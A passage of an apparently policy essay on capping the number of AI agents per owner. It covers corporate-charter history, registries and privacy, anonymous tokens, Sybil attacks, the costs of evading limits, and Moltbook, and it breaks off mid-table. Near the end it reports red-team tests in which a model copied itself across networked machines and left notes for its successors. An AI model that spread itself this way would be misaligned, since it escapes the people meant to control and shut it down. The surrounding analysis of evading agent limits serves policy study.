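Delaware enacted much the same law with lower fees. In 1913, under Governor Woodrow Wilson, New Jersey tightened its rules and lost much of its income from charters. It soon reversed course but never regained its lead. Scholars disagree about whether the 1913 reforms caused the decline. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, one paper dates the decline earlier and attributes it to other states copying New Jersey's law.

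The best-known criticism of this competition comes from *Louis K Liggett Co v Lee* (1933), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a yearly license fee that Florida introduced for retail stores in 1931. The owner of a single store paid $5, and a chain paid more for each additional store, with a further increase if its stores were in more than one county. Thirteen companies sued, and the Court struck down the extra charge for operating in several counties but allowed the fee to rise with the number of stores. A fee that rises with the number of agents an owner runs would be similar in form, so this part of the ruling could help a state that wanted to charge one.

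*Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933) argues for upholding the whole law and explains how companies had become so large. States had once limited the capital of business corporations because they feared monopoly and companies' power over workers. Massachusetts capped manufacturers' capital at $500,000 until 1871 and at $1 million until 1899. Pennsylvania removed its limits in 1905, Michigan in 1921 and Missouri in 1927. Brandeis described the states' competition for incorporations as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". He argued that the leading industrial states gave up their limits because companies could avoid them by incorporating elsewhere, not because legislators had stopped believing in them.

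His main example is New York, which abolished its maximum in 1890 after companies began leaving for New Jersey. Two years later, the governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modeled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have gone there. In the first seven months of 1899, New Jersey chartered 1,336 companies with more than $2 billion in authorized capital. The seven largest trusts in 1904 were all New Jersey companies.

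Brandeis thought the results were serious. By his account, 200 companies outside banking controlled about a quarter of the nation's wealth, and a few hundred people dominated all of them. Five of the chains that sued Florida ran 19,718 stores between them. He suggested that the state might reasonably fear that chains were turning independent shopkeepers into clerks. A translator who loses her clients to a firm with thousands of AI agents might not even be offered a clerk's job.

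### Whether the old limits were worth keeping

Brandeis somewhat overstates how common limits on capital were. He calls them "long universal", but Iowa's 1847 law had none, and Lamoreaux and Novak say the same of the laws New York and Pennsylvania had by mid-century. At least some states had decided against such limits before there was much competition for charters.

Lamoreaux and Novak also think the race was weaker than historians have usually claimed. Many states didn't take part, since cutting fees brought in enough revenue to be worthwhile only for small states. A company with a New Jersey charter still had to obey the laws of every state where it did business. At least thirteen states had antitrust laws by July 1890, when Congress passed the Sherman Act, and by 1929 all but eight had such laws or constitutional provisions against monopoly. In *Waters-Pierce v. Texas* (1900), the Supreme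 Court let Texas expel an affiliate of Standard Oil.

This is the more encouraging reading for people who want anyone to be able to create agents. Once states could no longer control how companies were created, they regulated what companies did, and courts backed them. Open entry also ended a system in which politicians gave bank charters to their friends.

But rules on conduct were slow to arrive and hard for single states to enforce. New York passed its general law in 1811, and the federal antitrust law came 79 years later. Lamoreaux and Novak report that state antitrust cases dwindled by the 1920s, because states struggled to act against national companies without harming their own economies. The federal government had to take over. This history supports regulating conduct only where a government is powerful enough to do it, and a national company could become too powerful for a state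 to regulate.

### How far agents resemble companies

The old general incorporation laws limited each company's size, lifetime and line of business, but not the number of companies. For agents, the closest equivalents are quotas on computing power, expiry dates and licenses for particular tasks, rather than a cap of fifty agents per person.

The ban on companies owning shares in other companies also has a rough equivalent for agents, which would be to let anyone create them but limit how many can work together. Under the ban, someone who formed fifty companies with $100,000 each couldn't put them all under one parent company. This restrained the pooling of many small units, which is also what matters in Crawley and Tanaka's model of cooperating agents. When New Jersey lifted the ban, a wave of mergers followed.

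The main difference is that companies needed people to do their work. A company that made cloth in 1811 needed weavers and a bookkeeper. Today anyone can file papers for a thousand companies, and some people do so to hide money, but a company with no staff can't answer the telephone or write a letter to the town. An agent does the work itself. Arbel and colleagues say that starting a new instance is "millions of times easier" than stealing a person's identity or manufacturing a corporate one. Needing people didn't stop companies from becoming very large, as Brandeis complained, but it slowed them down, and employees could quit, strike or talk to a newspaper.

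This also gave governments time. The number of American corporations took about a century to grow fifteenfold, while OpenAI had 10,000 agents at work within four days. If effective rules on conduct followed free creation in even a tenth of the time they took for companies, there would still be eight years of growth before the rules arrived.

Lawyers who apply the corporate precedent to AI draw different lessons from it. Werbach treats registering an agent as creating a new legal object, as filing papers creates a company, and compares registration with company registers and the numbers that identify securities. Arbel and colleagues note that many jurists were scandalized when the law first gave companies legal personality, and that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize organizations whose members govern them through software. Neither proposal limits how many agents anyone may have. Lynn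 LoPucki, a law professor, argued in 2018 for banning companies run by algorithms because she fears they would move to whichever place regulates them least, much as Brandeis's trusts moved to New Jersey.

Brandeis thought Florida could charge the chains whatever it liked because doing business as a corporation was a privilege that a state could grant or refuse. Running a program on one's own computer requires no such grant, so a law against starting a fifty-first agent would need another legal justification.

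A legislature could still limit the privilege, for example by giving limited liability only to AI-run companies that use less than a set amount of computing power, as New York gave it only to companies below $100,000. An owner could create more agents, but he would be liable for their debts with his house and savings, as partners in a business traditionally were. If another state offered the same protection without the limit, the legislature would be in New York's position in 1892.

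## Surveillance and concentrated power in a comprehensive registry

Some critics worry less about limits on agents than about the registry that most such limits would need. If the registry covered every agent and businesses checked it at every transaction, whoever ran it could watch what people do and shut them out of ordinary life.

### What a record of agents shows about their owners

Suppose a woman's agent handles her mail and errands, and a register records only which services the agent contacts and when. The agent contacts a cancer clinic on Monday morning, a life insurer an hour later, and a firm that drafts wills on Wednesday. Even without reading her messages, anyone who sees the list can guess that she is ill.

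*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which examines IDs, monitoring and activity logs for agents, concedes that if agents take over many human activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users. It also says that agents may be easier to watch than people, because most run through companies that offer them as a service. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) presents this ease of monitoring as an advantage, since developers can design agents to keep detailed records of their own activity. These records can cover more of a person's life than any single app does, because an agent may combine stored payment details, learned preferences and memories from many platforms. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) considers privacy rules written for separate apps insufficient for this.

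A register like the one Arbel and colleagues propose could let its operator track activities even if it lists only owners. The mill has to check the bakery's entry before it accepts an order. If it does so by asking the operator, the operator learns that the bakery dealt with the mill, and when. Once every business does this for every purchase, the operator has a log of transactions. A law could forbid keeping the log, but customers would have to trust the operator to obey it.

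Leaving users' names out of a registry protects their privacy only a little. Chan and colleagues warn in their proposal for AI system IDs that timestamps and incident reports could be enough to identify a user. If the company that runs an agent keeps a database linking IDs to accounts, attackers could steal it, and an overreaching government could force the company to say who is behind a particular agent.

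An agent can also expose people who never chose to use one. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, says that most agents read and save whatever appears on the user's screen, including private messages. It is especially concerned about groups on the encrypted app Signal that watch immigration officers, where one member's agent could expose the whole group. This danger exists without a registry, because the agent's provider may already hold the messages. A registry would make the messages easier to find by showing investigators which agent each person uses.

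### The power to refuse

If banks, airlines and mills turn away agents without a valid entry, whoever can cancel entries can stop a person from doing business through agents. The loss would be minor while people can still telephone or visit a shop, but much greater if those options disappear. Chan and colleagues think that agents with IDs may come to deal mainly with one another, leaving users no real choice but to accept the drawbacks of IDs.

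Companies may refuse innocent people without malice. They may want to add information about users to the IDs because it correlates with fraud, and then reject people who share some trait with fraudsters. Chan and colleagues compare this to software for detecting abusive comments, which can be biased against African American English.

People who run agents at home might also have to switch to a certified company, and *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that such companies may keep excessive logs or support the user's language poorly. This would add to the advantage that licensing already gives large firms. The paper also notes that a handful of companies rent out most computing power, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

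The most powerful operators may escape the register. Governments often exempt their own security services from such rules. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, or to those developed only for scientific research. A developer's internal agents also have little reason to show credentials, because they seldom deal with outsiders. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI put on the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, would probably never have encountered a party that checks them. A register that covered personal assistants but missed such teams would do little to limit concentrated power.

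*Severe Control Over AI Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would therefore require IDs only for business and government agents. Information held by personal agents would stay private unless a court ordered its release. The post argues that oversight by courts and civil organizations would protect only people in liberal democracies, about 7% of humanity by its count. It assumes that whoever issues an ID must see an agent's instructions and everything it knows, which Chan and colleagues don't require. Its proposal would also miss some harms from personal agents, such as those used by the resident who sent his town a thousand letters.

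### Journalists who send bots

Civil liberties groups are already opposing a narrower rule. GovTech's *New York May Ban Identity-Concealing Bots From News Sites* (June 2026) reported that state lawmakers had approved the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which covers crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the act would require anyone who crawls a news site to reveal who runs the crawler and every possible future use of the data. It would also let websites get court orders to unmask an operator without evidence that he broke the law.

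EFF argues that some crawlers are useful only because they are anonymous. The Markup, a nonprofit news site, investigated whether Amazon favored its own products in search results. Its crawlers posed as ordinary Firefox browsers so the reporters saw what customers saw. If the crawlers had identified themselves, Amazon could have blocked them. Facebook, for example, closed the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation. The Internet Archive (2026) adds that libraries use bots to save websites that are disappearing.

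In August, EFF signed a joint letter asking the governor to reject the bill (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul*). By then, three members of Congress had introduced a similar federal bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. EFF also opposes technical standards that would let sites admit only pre-approved bots with cryptographic credentials. It warns that sites could then charge for access and shut out researchers who can't pay, in an essay republished as Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*.

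EFF accepts that aggressive bots overload news sites, but says sites should slow them down regardless of who runs them. A site can do this only if it can tell visitors apart, which is difficult. Porcelli (2026) notes in *Clear Human Web* that many people can share one network address, and that software now passes every challenge in a widely used puzzle test with no more attempts than a person needs. Automated traffic made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. Sites therefore need some way to count visitors, but it needn't involve their names.

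### The American register of company owners

The United States has tried to build a register of ordinary business owners. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies. Companies had to give FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, the name, birth date, address and identity document of anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company or controlled it. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), the requirement took effect in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of entities.

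The Act exempted 23 kinds of organization, including banks, listed companies, and firms with more than 20 full-time employees and more than $5 million in sales in the United States. It did so because a company with an office and staff makes a poor shell and other agencies already supervise banks. But small businesses such as bakeries still had to register.

A small-business association challenged the Corporate Transparency Act in court on behalf of about 65,000 firms. In 2024 a federal court in Alabama ruled that Congress had exceeded its authority, because forming a company is not in itself commerce, according to TSCPA's *Court Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*. On appeal, the challengers called the Act an overbroad dragnet that gathered personal information for the police, according to Law360's *National Small Business United, et al v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*.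 Other courts blocked the Act nationwide. In January 2025 the Supreme Court paused one of those orders, but another remained in effect.

The Treasury then gave up most of the register. In March 2025 it exempted domestic companies through an interim rule, so the government had little left to enforce when the appeals court upheld the Act nine months later. The judges found the Act a proper use of Congress's power over interstate commerce and not an unreasonable search (Holland & Knight, 2025). Lewis Thomason's *Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) Update* reports that the court also thought the Act's many exemptions eased the constitutional concerns. In August 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what US persons had already filed. Only some foreign companies still have to report, and only about their foreign owners. Bramwell (2026), in *FinCEN Permanently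 Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the reporting rule a "burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners".

The privacy argument failed in court, but the Treasury acted on the complaint about paperwork. A full agent register would intrude much further than the Act, which required companies to report who owned them but not what they bought. Judges might accept a register of agents that buy and sell, since the appeals court relied on the commercial nature of companies. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that only reads the news for its owner.

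The episode also shows how much a registry depends on officials. The Treasury exempted millions of companies without Congress repealing the law, and officials with that power could also exempt favored firms. Deleting the data protects the people who filed, but another administration might have kept it and found new uses for it. The exemption also makes registration harder to argue for. Arbel and colleagues want the owners of AI-run companies to disclose who they are, but the government has just stopped requiring this of ordinary companies.

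### Pseudonyms that a court can open

Engineers have tried to design registers that reveal less. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in AI Frontiers, describe one that came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. It relies on pairwise pseudonyms, identifiers that differ for each service. For the bakery owner, it would work roughly like this.

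1. She registers her agent with a third-party registry and proves who she is.
2. The agent shows the mill one identifier and her bank another. If the mill and the bank compare their records, they find no match.
3. The mill decides how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, confirm that it is valid, or ask for part of the agent's profile, such as its spending limit.
4. If the agent cheats the mill, the mill starts a legal process. The registry, or a neutral party that holds the sensitive data, then discloses who is behind that identifier.

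Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a license plate. The identifier is more private, because a car shows the same plate on every street and cameras can follow it across a city. But the profile could undo some of this protection. If the mill and the bank both learn that an agent runs an unusual combination of models, they may recognize it as the same agent.

The main weakness is that the registry can connect all of a person's pseudonyms. A rule that only a court may open the records protects owners only as long as the government obeys its courts and no employee or thief gets unauthorized access. Collecting less information can reduce owners' exposure. *Visibility into AI Agents* cites the US regulator of commodity trading, which collects identifying information on traders above a set threshold. The paper also suggests giving investigators identifiable records only after they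 show a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves.

### Three agents per person

Another approach is to prove that someone is a person without recording which one. Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials in 2024. A trusted issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder can use it on websites without revealing their name. Porcelli's Clear Human Web is a similar proposal that would use the digital identity wallets EU countries must offer by December 2026 to give each person a limited number of anonymous tokens.

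Suppose a parliament takes comments for one month on a bill that would allow each person three agents. A citizen who owns a hundred agents would go through these steps.

1. The wallet on his phone shows the token issuer that he holds a valid state identity record, without sending his name. It also supplies a pseudonym that he uses only with that issuer.
2. His computer makes up three long random numbers, disguises them and sends them to the issuer. The issuer signs all three, notes that this pseudonym has had its three for the month, and refuses any more.
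3. His computer removes the disguise, which leaves three signed tokens that the issuer has never seen.
4. He gives one token each to three of his agents. The parliament's website checks the signature, makes sure that nobody has used the token there before, and lets the agent in.
5. His other 97 agents have no tokens, and the site rejects copies of the used ones.

The parliament learns that a person vouches for each agent, but not who he is, or even that the three belong to the same man. The issuer can't tell where he used the tokens, because of a technique called a blind signature. In simplified form, the issuer has a private number d and publishes a number e, chosen so that raising something to the power d and then to the power e gives back the original. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number. For a token m, the computer picks a random number r and sends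 m·rᵉ. The issuer signs this by raising it to the power d:

(m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r

The computer divides by r and keeps mᵈ, the signature on m. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e. Because r is random, the number that the issuer saw could have hidden any token.

The site counts sessions, so the citizen could still put all hundred agents behind one token, but they would share that session's speed limit. If a session lasts 24 hours and allows 100 pages an hour, his three tokens let him read at most 7,200 pages, however many agents he uses. For comments, the parliament could accept one letter per token.

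The example works because it involves only one website. The issuer can't count tokens per site, since it doesn't know where people use them. If he gets three tokens a month, he can visit only three sites with fresh tokens. If he reuses a token at a second site, the two sites could tell that they had the same visitor. If the issuer gives him 300 tokens so that he can browse normally, he can use all 300 on the parliament's website.

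Porcelli's eventual design avoids this by having the wallet compute a separate pseudonym for each site and period. Porcelli allows one per person. To allow three, the wallet could number them:

tag = F(secret, site, month, j), where j is 1, 2 or 3

F is a scrambling function that always gives the same result for the same inputs. The wallet would also attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the secret belongs to a valid identity record and that j is at most 3, without revealing the secret or j. A fourth agent would have to reuse a tag that the site has already seen, while a different site would get unrelated tags. Parts of this scheme exist in specifications, but no wallet supports it yet.

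### Sold, lost and refused credentials

People can sell their tokens. Idena, an earlier system that tested users to confirm each was a separate human, split into hidden pools, most of them run by people who at best paid participants for the use of their accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. The text of a thousand letters to parliament costs 35 cents on a cheap model, but sending them would mean paying 334 people about $8,350 at that price, which would deter a prankster but perhaps not a lobbying firm.

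Replacing lost credentials without letting people collect extra tokens is difficult. European wallets currently let users delete a pseudonym and create another, so one person could collect three tokens repeatedly. A strict limit would stop this, but someone who had really lost a phone would have no tokens until the next month. Tokens held by agents are also vulnerable to theft, much like the weakly protected keys that Cybernetica criticized in Estonia.

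People without the required identity documents get no tokens. Porcelli acknowledges that the design excludes residents of countries outside the EU and anyone without a suitable device. An undocumented migrant, who may have especially good reason to read anonymously, would be turned away from every site that required a token.

The issuer has less power than the operator of a full register, but it can still refuse people and sign tokens for machines. Sites that trusted a dishonest issuer would keep admitting machines it had signed tokens for until somebody removed it from the list of accepted issuers, and Porcelli leaves open who would maintain that list. A government that ran the issuer could learn who collects tokens and how often, though not what they read. It could also revoke a person's identity record, which would leave that person without tokens once the month's tokens expired.

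Anonymity makes abuse harder to stop and punish. If a visitor posts threats, the site can end the session but can't keep him out for the rest of the month. The issuer could refuse him new tokens, but it never learns what he did, and a court couldn't use the tokens to find him. Per-site pseudonyms would let the site block him but not identify him. Pseudonyms held by a registry would let a court find him, but they would also protect people less if someone misused the registry.

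Neither design suits every purpose, so it seems best to choose between them by what the agent is doing. Anonymous tokens are enough for reading and commenting, where a site mainly needs to limit volume, but not for buying on credit. Hadfield and colleagues similarly want stricter checks for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and making biological materials. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests giving priority to high-risk tools and to business uses over personal ones.

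### Several registries instead of one

Dividing the records among several registries would limit what any one operator could see, and a person refused by one could apply to another. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a draft modeled on the system for website names, would divide the records this way. But a government that controlled the proposed system's central authority could still set terms for every registry.

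Separate registries might also compete by checking less. Reid and colleagues expect conflicting incentives to cause new failures even among organizations that have agreed on common rules. A registry that earns a fee for each entry has a reason to be lenient, as New Jersey did when it sold company charters.

Having several issuers also weakens any cap per person. In Porcelli's analysis, the number of times one person can appear on a site in a given period is at most

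N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

where each k is the number of tokens that one accepted issuer gives a person. A site that accepts five issuers with three tokens each would have to tolerate fifteen agents per person. To keep the limit at three, the issuers could compare their lists of customers, which would recreate the single register. Or they could all derive their tokens from the same identity document, which only the state can issue and revoke.

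## Whether limits can be enforced as agents get cheaper to create

A limit on agents per owner fails if one owner can pass for many, a problem computer scientists studied long before AI agents existed. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) considered networks of strangers' computers that guard against faulty members by relying on several at once, which doesn't work if one participant can pose as a large share of the members. Douceur proved that this is always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under conditions he considered extreme and unrealistic. Roughly, all participants would need equal resources and would have to prove it at the same time. Otherwise, someone with ten times the computing power of the others could pass as ten members by doing the work expected of ten.

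Certification is the only approach that could completely eliminate Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many identities, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* (Levine, Shields and Margolin, 2006). But the certifying authority has to give each party exactly one identity, and Douceur offered no method for that. A state can use birth records and ID cards to do this for people. Agents have no birth records, so an authority that wants to limit them has to identify the people behind them.

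*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design without a central registrar, which it considers a poor fit for agents that owners copy and retire at machine speed. It assumes that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. The design ties each identifier to a fingerprint of the agent's model, a record of its behavior and a human who delegated the task. This should help to expose an owner who swaps in a different model after registering. It does less to limit the number of agents, because the human may use the same kind of self-made identifier as the agent, so someone creating many agents could also create identifiers for many invented owners.

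### What free identities cost everyone else

Letting people create identities freely also hurts those who have only one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large group of players who repeatedly meet at random and can change their names whenever they like.

Suppose a seller's agent earns $10 from an honest trade and $30 from a fraudulent one. Buyers shun any name that has cheated, but a new name is free, so the agent can cheat in every trade under a new name. Buyers can offset the gain from this by treating all newcomers badly. If every new name loses $20 on its first trade, an agent that keeps cheating and starting over earns $10 a trade, the same as an established honest seller. But an honest newcomer also bears the $20 loss, so it loses $10 on its first trade.

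Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues, and prove that when players can change names and occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation.

An agent that runs for twenty minutes can't earn back its dues through later trades, as a shop that expects to trade for years can. Its owner could pay once and let all his agents trade under his name, but then somebody has to check who the owner is. Reputations for individual agents have hardly begun to form. Of the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum's register, only 628 had received any feedback, and automated monitors wrote most of it, according to *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026).

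### The price of one more identity

Many services try to make fake accounts expensive by asking for something that costs money, such as a phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, ask what happens when several accounts can share one number. Say a number costs K, up to m accounts can share it, and each account has a further cost c that its owner can't share, such as solving a puzzle. Then g accounts cost

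g(K + c) with a separate number for each, or

K⌈g/m⌉ + gc with shared numbers,

where ⌈g/m⌉ means g/m rounded up. A service that assumes a separate number for each account can overestimate an attacker's total cost by a factor of up to m. As long as a number has room left, one more account costs only c.

One calculation uses prices from a 2014 study of Google accounts. A verification code for one account cost 14 cents, while a SIM card that could verify at least five accounts cost between 14 and 42 cents. The sign-up puzzle and an email address added about half a cent per account. Sixty accounts would cost $8.74 with a separate code for each, but between $2.02 and $5.38 with shared SIM cards. Market prices at the time were consistent with card sharing, since sellers offered verified accounts for 8.5 cents when creating a single one cost at least 14.6 cents.

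Those prices are old, and Maleki and colleagues don't claim to measure what an attack costs now. When they used recent average prices per code, 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain, the service's estimate was 1.2 to 4.3 times too high.

Charging more for codes can raise what honest users pay without affecting an attacker who buys SIM cards. Raising the cost that accounts can't share would affect the attacker, but raising it enough to bring the estimate close to the truth would more than double what an honest user pays. A limit on accounts per number works better. With SIM cards at 42 cents, a limit of three removes the whole saving from sharing a number, and someone with one account pays nothing extra. The service then has to record which accounts share a number, and honest people who need several accounts on one phone are worse off.

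In 2023 Tor, a network that hides where its users are browsing from, raised its limit on relays (the servers that pass on its traffic) from two to eight per internet address. In a model of the change, an attacker needed 118 addresses instead of 469 to control a quarter of one important class of relays. The attacker's total cost fell by between 8% and 72%, depending on how expensive an address is compared with running a relay.

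For a register of agents, the price of a credential matters less than how many agents can share it. If 50 agents could share one of the $20 security cards in the IETF's draft, 10,000 agents would need $4,000 worth of cards instead of $200,000.

Human attention is harder to share among identities. Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, propose that every identity must repeatedly solve a fresh puzzle within seconds to stay active. One person can solve only so many in an hour, so an owner with more identities needs more people. But in the 2014 study, human solvers charged only 70 cents for a thousand puzzles. At that rate, someone with 1,000 agents that each needed a puzzle solved every hour would pay $16.80 a day for solvers and $2,160 to run the agents at nine cents an hour each. The scheme also assumes that people are better than software at solving the puzzles under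 time pressure, and Maleki and colleagues accept that the puzzles will have to change as AI improves.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on January 27, 2026, shows what happens when nobody limits how many agents can share an owner. Owners claim their agents through X accounts, and nothing stopped one account from claiming hundreds. Within days the site reported 1.5 million agents. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, then discovered that anyone on the internet could read its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 17,000 human owners behind those agents, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have added millions, and it didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

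Only about 185,000 of the registered agents, some 12%, ever posted or commented, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). The owner total counts accounts, and one person can hold several. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) classified 18,651 owner accounts and found that 31% had no followers, which suggests that people created many of them just for Moltbook. Of the 22,020 agents in its early sample, 31% belonged to groups of agents with nearly identical names, the largest of which had 167 members. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports that a lookup of 1,494 owner accounts in August, which cost about $15, found that 213 had been suspended, renamed or deleted. A site could easily afford such checks, but after half a year one owner in seven would be hard to find.

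A cap on agents per account would have made them much more expensive to create. If each X account took one phone verification at 26 cents, 17,000 accounts would have cost about $4,400. With a limit of one agent per account, 1.5 million agents would have needed 1.5 million accounts, at a cost of $390,000.

Registers on public blockchains have the weakness that Douceur described. Owners used 394 wallets to register the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum within eight hours on January 29, and the top ten wallets held 51% of them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the top tenth of wallets hold more than 70% of the agents on Ethereum and on Base, but only 22% on BNB Smart Chain. The agents on BNB Smart Chain may belong to many small owners or to a few people with many wallets. Anyone can open a wallet for free, so the register doesn't show which.

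There seems to be no reliable count of agents that hide what they are. On Moltbook, people posed as agents, and that was just as hard to detect. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers about 2.2 million posts made there by the end of March but could not determine whether a given account was autonomous, directed by a person or simply a person. An ordinary website has far less information and will probably struggle to identify agents that pose as people.

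### When evading a limit pays

An owner who has reached his limit gains from adding one more agent if

b > c + pF

An operator profits from running an agent over the limit if its daily earnings exceed the daily cost of running and disguising it plus the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught that day times what he would lose. Suppose the agent earns $5 a day and costs $4, the chance of being caught is 1%, and the penalty is $200. The cost and expected penalty total $6, so he stays within the limit. If the daily cost falls to $0.50, the total is only $2.50, and he breaks it.

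The table gives the smallest penalty that would deter him.

| Running cost per day | Penalty needed at a 1% daily chance | Penalty needed at a 0.1% daily chance |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $100 | $1,000 |
| $2.00 | $300 | $3,000 |
| $0.50 | $450 | $4,500 |
| $0.05 | $495 | $4,950 |

Cheaper agents make limits harder to enforce, but only up to a point. With a 1% chance of detection, a $500 penalty is enough even if agents cost nothing, because the owner can't gain more than $5. Enforcement suffers more if detection becomes less likely or agents earn more. An agent that earned $200 a day would require a penalty of about $20,000, at least until competitors drove down the price of its work.

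The formula also explains why banning accounts achieves little. A website that catches a spam agent can usually only close its account, so F is the price of a new account, perhaps 26 cents. Even if the site caught every agent every day, an owner who earned a dollar a day from each would continue.

However, large evaders are easier to catch than small ones. If each of 1,000 unlawful agents has a 0.1% chance of discovery on a given day, the chance that somebody discovers at least one that day is 63%. The owner of a single unlawful agent would avoid discovery for almost three years on average. If investigators can trace one agent to its owner and from there to the rest, someone far over the limit is much more likely to lose all their agents than someone slightly over it.

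### Where a limit could catch an agent

The chance of discovery depends on whom the agent has to deal with. The developer of a closed model, whose weights are private, is in the best position to count agents, because every session runs on servers it owns or rents. But a cap there would, like AWS's quotas, miss customers who spread their agents over several companies, and it wouldn't cover the developer's own agents.

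Cloud companies know who rents a machine but can't easily tell whether the program running on it is an agent. In September 2026, NVIDIA announced software that keeps each agent in a sealed-off environment and can isolate one that tries to leave. Blycha and colleagues suggest that a regulator could have operators in regulated industries use such software to refuse contact with unregistered agents. They concede that this would not affect anyone who runs agents elsewhere.

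Banks already have to identify their customers. Blycha and colleagues report that some have begun to block other companies' agents from accessing customers' accounts, because the banks can't tell what the customer authorized. A bank can stop an unregistered agent from collecting money, but it can't count agents, because a thousand of them can collect money through one account and the bank sees only the payments.

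A website's operator can observe only what happens on its own pages. Blycha and colleagues cite a finding by Reid and colleagues that nobody can enforce a duty for agents to disclose themselves, because an undeclared agent can use the pages made for people. Large platforms where people log in can demand credentials anyway, but a small shop that did so would lose customers, and a town would lose comments from residents.

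A chip register with meters would detect large operators whatever software they use, but it would have the same gaps as a compute quota. In AULA, a chip built into a drone, car or robot could hold the device's permission to act and stop the device when someone revoked that permission. But the chip couldn't keep an intruder from using the device's processor to run a model.

Some agents have to pass several of these checks, which raises their chance of being caught. If an agent needs a rented model, a cloud account and a bank account, and each provider has an independent 10% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. An agent that runs on its owner's hardware and only posts on websites faces one check, probably the weakest.

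### Models on private hardware

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it at home without the developer or a cloud company. Blycha and colleagues concede that AULA can't stop this, and it has no way to hold a software agent to its permissions on home hardware.

Running such agents can be cheap. By NVIDIA's figures, one GB300 chip can serve 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, using about 16 watts for each. If the chip costs $40,000 and lasts four years, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, each agent costs about 54 cents a day. This leaves out cooling, the rest of the machine and idle time, but it is close to the $0.50 at which the owner in the example started to break the limit. However, the chip is an expensive asset that a register could trace and a court could seize. An owner with a gaming computer has much less to lose, but he can run only a few agents, and weaker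 ones.

The inequality stops working if an agent has no owner. Blycha and colleagues describe tests that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published in October 2026, in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a small network in four trials out of five. The testers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result doesn't mean that the model could spread across the real internet. But each copy left notes for the next, and the share of attempts in which the model set itself up on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% in later generations. The team expects that models small enough to run on internet-connected devices will be able to do this by the end of 2026.

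Fines cannot deter an agent like that, because there is nobody to pay them. A register could still keep it from renting computing power from people who check the register, or from selling them its work. But the agent could go on using stolen machines, a problem Blycha and colleagues leave to network security.

They conclude that a government that starts its register late begins with many unregistered agents. The register's benefit rises with the share of agents in it, and that share falls for as long as people deploy agents without registering them. They are running simulations to measure the benefit but haven't yet published results.

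### Registering somewhere more lenient

An owner who would rather not hide agents can register them in a country with looser rules. Shipowners have long registered their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, where taxes and rules are lighter, and New Jersey attracted companies with lax charter laws. A country with a lax register of agents could attract business in the same way.

Other countries can respond to lenient registration by setting the legal terms for any agent that acts in their economies, which Blycha and colleagues point out is possible even if the model and the chips are abroad. A bank in Sydney would ask a foreign agent for a registry entry that Australia accepts, much as port inspectors check foreign ships whatever flag they fly. A lenient registration would then be worth little to an owner who wants to receive Australian customers' money through Australian banks.

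A national cap on agents doesn't help when only the finished work crosses the border. If a country allowed its translation firms fifty agents each, a firm abroad could run fifty thousand and email the results. The customer would receive the same kind of file whether a person or an agent had written it, and the customer's bank would see an ordinary payment to a foreign company. The cap would then put domestic firms at a disadvantage and barely change the number of agents worldwide.

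### Which agents a limit would reach

Whether limits can be enforced depends on what the law tries to limit. Nobody can stop people from starting agents on machines they own, but keeping unregistered agents away from banks, airlines and large platforms looks feasible, because those companies are few and easy to hold responsible.

Even where gatekeepers check credentials, it is hard to limit how many agents each owner runs, because many agents can share one valid credential. Gatekeepers could instead limit what agents can do with each credential in a day, much as SAGA does with its tokens.

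| Agents | Whom they have to deal with | Would a limit hold? |
|---|---|---|
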